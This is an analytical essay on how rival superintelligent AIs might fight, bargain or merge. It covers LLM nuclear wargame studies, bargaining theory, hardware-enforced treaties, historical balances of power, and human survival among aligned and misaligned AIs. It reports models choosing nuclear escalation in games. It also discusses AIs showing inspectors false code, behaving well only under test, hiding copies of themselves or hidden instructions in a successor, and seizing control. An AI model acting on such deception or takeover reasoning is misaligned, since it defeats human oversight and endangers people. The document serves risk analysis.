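Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents, although it had already chosen very aggressive actions. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately.

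Threats did little to stop the other side. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and after 18% of actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The few threats that worked mostly came from a side that had carried out earlier threats. Superintelligent rivals might never get the chance to build a reputation for following through if the first serious attack ended the conflict.

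In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. An AI about to lose its lead would also face a deadline, so its restraint in calm conditions may be a poor guide to how it would act then.

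Payne also concludes that rivals escalated faster when they believed each other's threats, which would count against deterrence, but the evidence is thin. Two copies of Claude had high credibility, and their game went nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility, but their game lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility, and their game went nuclear on the first turn.

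Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint with a different design. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend an action, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options for a nuclear-armed state were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

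The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival trying to deter such a model could not be sure it would respond to the same threat the same way each time. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect those countries' real policies.

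Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their design. Payne's models fought an opponent over many turns and tried to win, while the models in the study by Jensen and colleagues acted as advisers and answered one multiple-choice question. That study also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and its list of options left out actions such as private messages or conditional offers.

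*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* gave nine models the last round of a game between two invented countries and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The game can't test deterrence, because only one country has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate.

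The models in these studies are far from superintelligent, and newer ones have replaced several of them. They learned about nuclear strategy from human writing and may have treated the exercise as fiction. They also stood to lose nothing more than a game, so their choices can't show whether an AI would hold back from attacking to protect something it valued.

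## Could rival AIs divide the world by agreement instead of fighting?

War destroys part of whatever the two sides are fighting over, so if both could foresee how a war would end, both would gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational states still fight mainly because they hide information from each other or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Superintelligent AIs could have both problems, but they might be able to bind themselves to a deal in ways that governments can't. The evidence here is theory about states, proposals for hardware that nobody has yet built, and one fictional scenario.

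### Which deals beat war?

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as all the world's computing power. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, and B the rest, is better than war for both.

In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and the two sides' losses from war are *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ, the range of such deals runs from *p* − *c*ᴀ to *p* + *c*ʙ. Its width equals their combined losses. If an AI could delete its rival in an afternoon and each side's loss from fighting were only 0.01, the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal also reflects strength, so an AI nearly certain to lose a war could expect very little from a deal.

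Fearon's result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. An AI might break both assumptions if it needed nearly all the world's resources to achieve its goal and half of them were useless to it. The rivals could then hold a lottery that gave A everything with probability 0.6. A would expect 0.6 from the lottery instead of 0.5 from war, and B would expect 0.4 instead of 0.3. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) concludes that deals better than war exist even for indivisible prizes and for rivals who like risk. The difficulty is getting everyone to honor the deal, because the loser of a lottery for the whole world would have a strong reason to break it.

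### Secrets and bluffs

Rivals may disagree about who would win. Suppose each side expects to lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A will want at least 0.7 of the prize and B at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole. Fearon argues that fully rational rivals with the same information would agree on the odds, so such a disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't.

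Telling the truth may not solve this. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan could have said that its army was better than Russia thought, but Russia would have had no reason to believe it. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have failed. An AI that had found a way into its rival's computers would face the same problem, since the rival would repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

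A rational AI may accept some risk of war to get better terms. Suppose A knows the odds but not how much a war would hurt B, and thinks any harm from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely. B would accept a demand for 0.6 however much war would hurt it. If A demands 0.65 instead, there is a 25% chance that B fights, which would leave A with an expected 0.5, but A's overall expected result still rises to 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.61. B can't prevent this by announcing how much war would hurt it, because it would say "hardly at all" whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war in a model of this kind.

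Superintelligent AIs might judge each other better than governments do, but they would have little evidence to use. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein points out that test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, that AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Goldstein is writing about wars between AIs and humans, who may also reason very differently from each other. That difference might be less of a problem between two AIs.

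Better information would not always bring peace. Powell notes that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength quite well, but many such wars continue for years.

### When a future shift in power spoils a deal

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

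| A's chance of winning | A expects from war | B expects from war | Shares for A that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (now) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.9 (soon) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 |

B can expect 0.3 if it fights now. If it waits, A can demand everything, because war would then be worth nothing to B. A may promise to leave B with 0.35 forever, which both would prefer to war today, but A would gain by breaking that promise once it was stronger. B therefore fights now unless A can commit itself to the promise or compensate B in advance. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

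According to Powell, bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the amount A can secure by fighting rises by 0.3, while peace saves only 0.2. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.75, the shift would be 0.15, and B could accept a deal that gave it most of the savings.

The speed of the shift affects whether A can compensate B. In a simplified example, the prize produces 1 unit a year for 20 years, war would reduce what each side can expect by 0.1 a year, and A always takes as much as B will tolerate. If A starts with a 0.6 chance of winning, fighting immediately is worth (0.4 − 0.1) × 20 = 6 to B. Suppose A's chance jumps to 0.9 after one year. Fighting would then be worth nothing to B, so A would leave it nothing from that point on. The most A can offer B before the jump is the first year's entire output of 1, which is less than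 6, so B fights. If A's chance instead rises by 0.03 a year for ten years, waiting one year lowers the value of fighting only from 6 to 0.27 × 19 = 5.13. A can give B the difference of 0.87 out of the first year's output, and smaller amounts in later years.

Patience makes compensation harder. If the prize lasted 1,000 years, B would lose about 30 units by waiting one year, far more than A could give it. An AI that planned for the distant future might therefore fight over a shift that a government would accept.

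Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to cause large and fast shifts in power: capabilities grow with more data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may improve themselves. These reasons apply most directly when only one side is an AI. Two AIs that improved at the same rate might each keep the same odds of winning. But a discovery, such as a way to break the other's encryption, could change those odds within days, and neither AI could be sure which of them would make the next one.

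An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. A would need at least 0.65 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and B would need at least 0.45, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Threatening to punish betrayal later doesn't help, because the victim wouldn't survive to carry out the threat.

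What rivals bargain over can also be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Similarly, an AI that hands over chips will be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon found that this need not lead to war if small concessions change each side's chance of winning only slightly. Powell adds that if war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, a single concession must change that chance by at least 0.25 to make war certain. Rivals could trade chips a few at a time, but they couldn't divide up a discovery that gave access to all of a rival's machines.

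### The case against bargaining between AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model because they think both of Fearon's problems would affect rival AIs. They argue that a trailing AI has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterward. They add that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning will stay the same or rise over time. Any concession would then only make a later attack more tempting.

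The claim about growth depends on how capability affects the chance of winning. Suppose each AI gains one unit of capability a day and the leader is 60 days ahead. On the leader's day 120, it has 120 units to its rival's 60, and if chances are proportional to capability, it wins with probability 0.67. On day 600 it has 600 units to 540, and its chance falls to 0.53. If only the difference in capability mattered, its chance would stay constant. When the odds are evening out, the leader has a reason to attack early, and the trailing AI is the one that must make a believable promise.

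Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that AIs would keep bargains only if their designers gave them a drive to do so, in which case they would not simply maximize expected value. This seems too strong, because an AI that only maximized expected value would still choose to bind itself if a binding deal was worth more than war. In the example, A would do better by locking in 0.65 permanently than by fighting B now for an expected 0.5. To make such a deal, A needs a way to bind itself that B can check.

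Fearon describes a less exotic solution, in which the rising side limits its new strength or transfers some of it. European powers that gained territory were sometimes willing to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. A could similarly give B enough chips to keep A's chance of winning from rising. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the leader might keep an agreement if it had much to gain from trade. The threat of retaliation could also enforce some deals, particularly where cheating would bring only a small advantage.

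### Could AIs inspect each other's code?

An AI's decisions come from its software and weights, which it could in principle show to a rival. AI A could give AI B the exact program that would control A's weapons. B could run that program through millions of simulated situations, including ones in which A had become much stronger, and check whether the program ever broke the agreement. A could do the same with B's program. Each program could also contain a rule to keep the agreement only if the other program would too.

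The code A shows B may not be the code it runs. Even if it is, B may not understand what a trillion weights will do, and a program that recognized B's simulations could behave well only during the test. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could make other countries less likely to start a preventive war over AI, lists verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved technical problems and notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behavior. A superintelligent AI would be a better inspector than any human, but the AI trying to deceive it would also be superintelligent.

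Inspection can also be dangerous for the AI that allows it. B could search A's code for flaws or copy its best ideas. The rivals might reduce this risk by inspecting each other on a sealed machine that reported only whether each program passed, though both would have to trust the machine.

A might also hide a copy of itself with different instructions. A copy fits on a small drive, so B could never be sure it had found every copy. An agreement would probably have to control computers rather than copies, because a hidden copy can do little without a computer to run on.

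### Hardware that enforces a promise

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way for states to verify and enforce agreements about AI. Each AI chip would come with a small processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing, or stop it from doing forbidden work. States could use such chips to limit how much computing power anyone put into one model, or to make the leader share its best models. The chips could also let each side disable much of the other's AI hardware.

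The rules would change only if all or most of the parties signed the update cryptographically. A state that became stronger could not release its chips from the rules on its own. It could leave the agreement by making new chips without the guarantees, but that would give others time to react. Unlike A's promise to B, a promise enforced this way could survive a shift in power.

The design limits computing power, but a side could still get ahead by finding better algorithms. The chip's designer might also include a secret way around the rules. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs which distrust each other could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed.

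They also propose examining a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and would almost certainly find one if there were 10,000. If there were only ten, the chance would be 1%. Sampling may therefore be enough to stop a rival from secretly building a large data center, but not to stop it from running one small hidden copy.

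In the worst case Aarne and Petrie describe, one party secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuses to approve any change to those rules, leaving everyone else bound by them. Superintelligent AIs would be better than people at designing secure chips but also at finding such flaws, so it is unclear whether the hardware would be more trustworthy if they were the ones using it.

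The power to disable a rival's chips could become a first-strike weapon. Operating permits that expired gradually unless the other side renewed them would be safer than an instant off switch, because each side would have time to respond.

### Promises and threats use the same tools

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. In the first example, A could irreversibly commit to fight unless it got 0.69. B would then do better to accept 0.31 than to fight for 0.3. But B could also commit to fight unless it got 0.49. Whichever AI committed first, and could prove it, would get most of the gains from peace. If both committed before learning what the other had done, they would go to war, because their demands add up to 1.18, more than the 1 available.

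This is called a commitment race, and fast AIs might enter one before thinking through the consequences. They could avoid it by agreeing on how to bargain before making any commitments, but each would have to believe that the other had not already made one.

### Building a successor together

Two AIs could also stop being rivals by building a new AI that served both of their goals and handing over their resources to it. If A and B each wanted as much as possible of the same resources, the new AI might use 60% of them for A's goal and 40% for B's. If A cared mostly about resources near Earth and B about distant galaxies, the new AI could give both nearly everything they wanted.

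A successor could also free the resources that the AIs would otherwise spend on staying armed. In the earlier example, two AIs each received 50 units a year and spent 20 on arms. If they signed a treaty but remained suspicious of each other, each would still have only 30 left for its goal, whereas a successor that both trusted could devote the full 50 to each AI's goal.

The rivals would still have to bargain over how much weight each goal gets. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale AI risks, suggests that shared control of powerful AI systems could prevent wars over how to use them, but notes a tension between fairness and successful negotiation. For example, if A had a 0.7 chance of winning a war and would suffer losses of 0.1 from fighting, it could expect 0.6 from war and would reject equal weights, even though they might look fair.

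*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from the AI Futures Project, includes such a deal, in which an American AI called Agent-5 and the AI of the Chinese company DeepCent jointly create a successor. The project built the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence that such a deal would work.

*AI 2027 Response* doubts that the two AIs would agree to this. It argues that an AI's values depend on its whole architecture, and that extracting them and putting them into another system might take too much computation even if someone knew how. The two AIs might prefer war to the risk of creating a successor that misunderstood their values. Or they might agree to a lottery to decide which AI is eliminated, which the response compares to Russian roulette. A lottery avoids having to combine their values, but it only works if the loser can't back out.

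The values problem looks less serious for AIs that can state their goals simply. If one AI wanted paperclips and another wanted staples, they could write a formula for dividing the steel. An AI with goals as complicated and vague as most people's would find it much harder to check that a successor shared them. Either AI might also hide instructions in the successor that would make it favor that AI later. The more capable AI would be better at hiding them, so the weaker one might insist on a design simple enough for it to check completely.

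The handover is also risky, because whichever AI gave up its weapons first would be at the other's mercy. The two AIs could reduce this risk by each handing over 1% of its resources at a time. An AI would then gain little by cheating at any step, as long as no single step included something decisive.

### One power without a war

If the successor worked, the rivalry would end without either side defeating the other. The successor would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but both AIs' goals would still shape what happened, unlike after a conquest. The deal would not necessarily give human interests any weight.

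A binding treaty can have much the same effect if the original AIs survive. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, describes an AI called Consensus-1 that rules Earth and enforces a treaty dividing the resources of space. Each party to such a treaty could do what it liked with its share, but the parties would no longer be independent powers if none could overrule the enforcer. A looser agreement that any party could abandon would leave the world multipolar, with all the problems of shifting power.

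Merging is harder with more than two rivals. In the follow-up scenario, the leading American company has two strong competitors, each only a month behind. Suppose three AIs have 40, 30 and 30 units of strength, and the leader begins to merge with one of the others. The third would soon face an opponent with 70 units, so it would have a reason to attack before the merger finished. The merging pair could try to keep the merger secret or invite the third to join. If they invited it, all three would have to trust the same successor.

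The successor would also have to keep serving all the original goals as it improved itself. If its interpretation of one goal slowly changed, the AI that had held that goal would no longer exist to object, or would be too weak to do anything about it. Two rivals that doubted they could prevent this might prefer to stay separate and armed, even if that left them poorer.

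## What does the history of rival states show about whether balances last?

AIs that stayed separate and armed would have to keep each other in check, as rival states have tried to do for thousands of years. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought states generally succeed. He argued that when one state threatens to dominate, the others ally against it, build up their own strength or copy its methods, because they want to survive. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) quote his claim in *The Balance of Power in World History* that hegemony, or domination by one state, has led back to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". If Waltz was right, a lasting balance among AIs might need little more than several AIs that want to survive.

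### Balances outside Europe

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, checked this claim against eight cases from more than two thousand years of history. They left out modern Europe because scholars had built the theory from European history, which therefore could not confirm that the theory held elsewhere. The cases in the companion book by Kaufman and colleagues include Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia up to 1900.

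In these cases, one power repeatedly came to dominate. Wohlforth and colleagues found that this was likely when the leading state could absorb and govern what it conquered, so that each conquest made it stronger, and when no new powers entered from outside. Newcomers often joined the European system, most notably Russia and the United States, and they helped contain whichever state was strongest at the center. Geography had no consistent effect. The sea helped protect Greece from Persia, but it gave Rome a route for expansion.

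Eight chosen cases can't show how often balances fail. Wohlforth and colleagues argue that their choice of cases doesn't matter because they are refuting a universal law, which takes only one clear counterexample. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, comes closer to giving a rate by classifying the East Asian system at 25-year intervals over almost three thousand years. Wilkinson found no normal condition to which the system kept returning, whether several rival powers, one leading power, or a single empire.

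Domination in these studies also requires much less control than a singleton would have. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated if one state has military and political control over most of it. Rome qualifies even though it never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. Scholars also disagree about how many great powers there are now. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world still had only one, and a reply published by the Cato Institute used the same indicators to argue the opposite.

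*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review essay, suggests that a weak version of Waltz's theory might survive. In that version, threats push states to resist a rising power, but their resistance may not be enough.

### Why Qin conquered China and nobody conquered Europe

Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who co-wrote the 2007 study with eight others, had already compared China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815, two systems that began alike and ended differently (Hui 2004, *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*).

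For three centuries, China's rival states behaved as Waltz would expect, and every state that tried to dominate the others failed. An alliance stopped the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and another rival stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but a neighbor conquered Wu 33 years later.

In 356 BC, the fairly weak western state of Qin began a series of reforms. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and set up an administration that reached down to individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed them heavily and conscripted them. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of 161 wars involving great powers. Afterward it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51.

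The other six major states had strong reasons to unite, but they responded jointly to only eight of Qin's 51 wars. Three of the alliances defeated Qin, though never decisively. The six also kept attacking each other, in 27 of the 95 wars. For decades Qin wasn't obviously the main danger, because Qi was stronger. Qin became the unmistakable threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, and by then most of the others were badly weakened.

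Qin also worked to keep its enemies apart. It once offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometer) to abandon an alliance with Qi. When he did, Qin handed over only six. In 247 BC, after an allied army had beaten it, Qin bribed officials to spread a rumor that the allied commander wanted his king's throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance fell apart. In formal models of coalitions, a weak state can sometimes protect itself with a well-timed offer, but the leading state can make offers too, and Qin often made false ones.

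By 257 BC, Qin held about half of all the territory, and the other six states together could no longer match it. Qin conquered them one at a time between 230 and 221 BC.

Hui argues that Europe's would-be conquerors were less effective largely because of how they raised armies and money.

| | Qin after its reforms | France and the Habsburgs in the 16th and 17th centuries |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers** | Conscripts from its own population | Mostly mercenaries hired through contractors |
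| **Money** | Direct taxes on land and people | Loans, often repaid by signing away future taxes |
| **Officials** | Appointed on merit | Often bought their posts |
| **Defeated armies** | Killed in large numbers so that the enemy could not recover | Usually spared |

Mercenaries mutinied when they weren't paid, and both royal houses were often close to bankruptcy. The houses could win battles but seldom keep what they won. On this account, Europe stayed divided partly because its strongest states were too weak to defeat each other for good. Wars were still frequent under this balance. According to *The Past and Future of War*, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the 16th and 17th centuries and 71% of the time in the 18th.

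After its revolution, France adopted conscription, direct rule and promotion on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating Europe. But he relied on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 troops that invaded Russia in 1812, and several later changed sides. Qin had raised an army of 600,000 from its own people, although France had more inhabitants than all the warring Chinese states combined.

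Comparing two systems can't prove which difference was decisive, and Hui thinks neither outcome was predictable. But the comparison undermines the idea that Europe's balance was the natural result and China's unification was an accident.

### Must rivalry end with one power?

Writers on AI now use this history to argue about the future. David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that the world will probably come under a single military power, perhaps within 50 years. His essay is mostly about what should happen next, but he supports the prediction by describing the alternative. Hostile powers would have to keep building better AIs and weapons forever, even as they spread into space. Either none would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the rest, or every one that did would decide not to. Matolcsi considers this possible but unlikely.

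The writer 1a3orn objected that people in this debate tend to assert, without showing, that rivalry must end in one power. 1a3orn added that the system of sovereign states has remained divided among many powers for centuries. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that a single power may seem natural partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. Matolcsi replies that when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states. Today about seven cover the same territory, and nearly all of them belong to both the European Union and NATO.

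The longer record shows the same trend. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes how, over 12,000 years, many small bands, tribes and chiefdoms merged into far fewer large states, with many reversals. But mergers can leave seven states rather than one, and the German states joined larger units partly to withstand other large units. Elsewhere, the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires broke up.

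The long survival of the modern state system is weaker evidence that balances last than it seems. If the system began in 1648, it is 378 years old. The Chinese system had already lasted 300 years when Qin began its reforms, and an observer at the time could have wrongly concluded from its age that it would last.

The long-run outcome depends heavily on whether domination can end. Suppose that each year a balance has a 1% chance of giving way to one dominant power, and a dominant power has a 1% chance of falling. In the long run, the world would spend half its time in each condition, which is roughly the kind of record Wilkinson describes. Now suppose that a dominant power never falls. After 500 years, there is a 99% chance that one power is in permanent control, even though balances are no more fragile than before.

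No historical empire was permanent. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, only 15 years after unifying China. Matolcsi's prediction is therefore strongest if a dominant AI, or a state with one, could prevent the revolts and breakdowns that ended earlier empires, but we can't learn from history whether it could.

### Why was Bertrand Russell wrong about the year 2000?

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction in 1951. He expected that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseen happened, humanity would have died out, returned to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or come under a single government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these had happened by 2000. The United States was by far the strongest country, but it could not have disarmed Russia or China.

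Matolcsi's main explanation is that military technology did not keep advancing as fast as Russell expected. In 2000, hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody had a reliable way to intercept long-range missiles. He argues that Russell's prediction may still come true if AI brings back rapid progress.

The timing doesn't fit well. Economists usually date the general slowdown in technology to the 1970s. In the ten years after Russell's essay, the superpowers built the hydrogen bomb, the intercontinental missile and the missile submarine. Much of this rapid change made retaliation more certain. So the effect of new technology on retaliation may matter more than the speed of progress, and nobody knows whether AI will make retaliation more or less certain.

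Treaties are another possible explanation. The 1972 agreement to limit missile defenses helped preserve each side's ability to retaliate. But it came 21 years after Russell's forecast, and it was easier to sign because the defenses didn't work very well.

A third explanation is that leaders learned to fear nuclear war. Russell heard politicians on both sides talk as if they could win one, and such talk later became much rarer. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because leaders might have kept hoping to win if someone had built a good defense against missiles.

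The world may also have been lucky. Matolcsi guesses that there was about a 50% chance of either a nuclear war or something close to a world government by 2000. Neither happened. If Russell was 90% sure of his forecast, that outcome was five times as likely on Matolcsi's view as on Russell's, which is fairly good evidence against Russell. But it was only twice as likely if deterrence was certain to work as it was on Matolcsi's view, so half a century of survival is only weak evidence that the system was safe rather than lucky.

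### Has the balance between attack and defense really stayed the same?

Weapons have changed enormously over the centuries, but death rates in war have gone up and down without a lasting trend. Some people find this reassuring because it suggests that new technology usually helps both sides, so AI might too.

But deaths are a poor measure of the balance, and better ones are scarce. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) notes that researchers have relied heavily on the First World War both to develop and to test theories of offensive advantage. It also describes Ted Hopf's study of Europe in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. The number of major powers changed between the two periods, but wars were about equally frequent. Hopf argues that this was because the offense-defense balance had hardly changed. This is some evidence that the balance can be steady, but it covers only 64 years.

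Even if the offense-defense balance rarely changes, rivals may not be safe. The political scientist Robert Gilpin credited Qin's victory to better offensive weapons. Hui doubts that ancient hand weapons favored conquest while the artillery of early modern Europe favored defense. If Hui is right, Qin overturned a centuries-old balance of power through better organization and diplomacy, without a revolution in weapons.

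Long-run averages can also hide short periods of great danger. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, but viewed over a century, the bomb looks like a technology that both sides acquired. A state with a monopoly on a new weapon still needs time to produce it in quantity, and the United States had few bombs in those years. An AI might be able to use a new method of attack on every target within days. Its rivals could then be defeated before they caught up, even if they would have needed only a few years to restore the balance.

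### Where AIs differ from states

An AI would probably find it much easier than a state does to absorb its conquests, which was the condition that mattered most in the study by Wohlforth and colleagues. Qin needed officials in every district to tax and conscript the people it had conquered, and many empires failed at this. An AI that captured a data center could load copies of itself onto the chips and put them to work the same day. It would not face a rebellion, though the losing AI might destroy the chips before they were captured.

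Distance also weakened states, because armies had to march and governors far from the capital could ignore orders. An AI could run copies of itself wherever it had computers, and messages between them could cross the Earth in a fraction of a second.

The other condition, a lack of newcomers, depends on whether people keep building new AIs. New AIs might limit a leading AI, as Russia and the United States limited the strongest states in Europe, so the leading AI would have a reason to stop companies from building them.

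Some differences between AIs and states would help the weaker side. Qin won partly by bribing ministers and getting good generals dismissed, but a copy of an AI would be hard to bribe if it wanted exactly what all the other copies wanted. AIs might also copy a rival's improvements more readily than states do. Kaufman and colleagues point out that reforms often fail because they hurt powerful people inside the state, such as nobles who would lose their posts, and an AI would have no such people inside it.

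Rivals would still need time to respond to a growing threat. Qin's rivals had 63 years between the fall of Qi, when the danger became unmistakable, and the last conquest. If events moved 10 to 100 times as fast, as Kokotajlo assumed in his argument about gradual takeoff, rivals would have between eight months and six years. AIs could plan and form alliances much faster than Chinese kings did, so even eight months might be enough for them to agree on a response. But building a large power plant or chip factory with today's industry would take longer than eight months, and the governments and companies that still controlled such things might take longer than that to decide what to do.

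## Would a lasting balance among AIs leave humans room to survive?

A balance among rival AIs could last even if humans died out. To survive alongside them, humans would need an AI whose goals included keeping them alive, or some way to impose serious losses on an AI that harmed them. The arguments about whether humans would have either protection rely on thought experiments, simple economic models and loose historical parallels.

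### How many AIs would have to be aligned?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligent AIs would be safer for people than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of living under an aligned AI. If many AIs coexist, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and those could act as people's advocates. They add that people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

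If each of 20 AIs has a 0.10 chance of being aligned, independent of the others, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. But developers train their models on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so one undetected flaw in a common method could misalign them all. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.10, the same as with a single AI. If four companies each build five AIs, and only AIs from the same company succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

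Whether a shared fate is bad for people depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to keep them safe:

| How the 20 AIs' alignment is related | Chance that at least 1 is aligned | At least 5 | At least 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.88 | 0.04 | Less than one in a million |
| Four companies with five AIs each | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| All share one fate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If one aligned AI is enough to protect people, they should want the AIs to be as different as possible. If protection takes a majority, 20 independent AIs are nearly hopeless, and people would do better with AIs that are either all aligned or all misaligned. So we can't conclude from the thought experiment that more AIs are safer without some view of what a few aligned AIs could achieve among many misaligned ones.

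Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, think a 10% chance of each AI turning out good is far too high an estimate. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that if people could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might negotiate a tenth of the universe for humanity. But they argue that an AI has to care about people in just the right way, and that nobody is close to achieving that 10% of the time. If each AI had an independent 0.1% chance of being aligned, the probability of at least one aligned AI among 20 would be 0.02. It would take about 2,100 AIs to raise that to 0.88.

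Beren Millidge sees a reason for humanity's odds to improve. If no AI can take over, developers can learn from one that turns out badly before they build the next. He notes that alignment researchers in 2015 could not have aligned GPT-4 without having seen a system like it, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. Developers can keep learning this way only while people still control how AIs are made.

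### What could an aligned minority do?

Millidge argues that a rogue AI need not be catastrophic if defense is at least as easy as attack. A large enough proportion of aligned AIs could contain it and eventually shut it down, much as societies cope with a minority of violent criminals. If attack is much easier, one rogue could do immense damage or take over. The comparison with crime fits a world where most AIs are aligned. If 90% were misaligned, the aligned AIs would be outnumbered, and strong defenses would at best let them hold out.

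Aligned AIs might achieve more by choosing sides. Suppose two hostile blocs each hold 45% of the world's resources and the aligned AIs hold 10%. Whichever bloc they join would have a majority, so they could demand people's safety in return for joining. Like a weak state in a coalition, they have this leverage only while they can turn a losing side into a winning one. They would lose it if an AI that was indifferent to people held 6 of those 10 percentage points, because that AI could give either bloc a majority and the aligned AIs' remaining 4% would be too little to do so.

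For a while, people might be able to influence which AI prevails. When the first superintelligent AIs appear, people will probably still run the power plants, chip factories and armies, and two evenly matched AIs would both want their help. People would lose this leverage once AIs had robots that could do the same work.

Competition could also erode whatever protection people start with. An AI that spends part of its resources on people has less to invest in its own growth. If the aligned AIs hold 10% of all resources and grow by 8% a month while the rest grow by 10%, the aligned share falls to about 5% after three years and 1% after ten. Millidge also worries about a slower change, in which the values of AIs that keep learning from each other may shift. Almost any random change in an aligned AI's values would make it less aligned.

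How fast this happens depends on how many resources it takes to care for people. Feeding and housing everyone might take a trivial part of a superintelligent economy, in which case the aligned AIs would grow almost as fast as their rivals. Protecting everyone from hostile superintelligences could take far more, and an aligned AI couldn't postpone that protection until the competition was over.

### Would AIs include people in their agreements?

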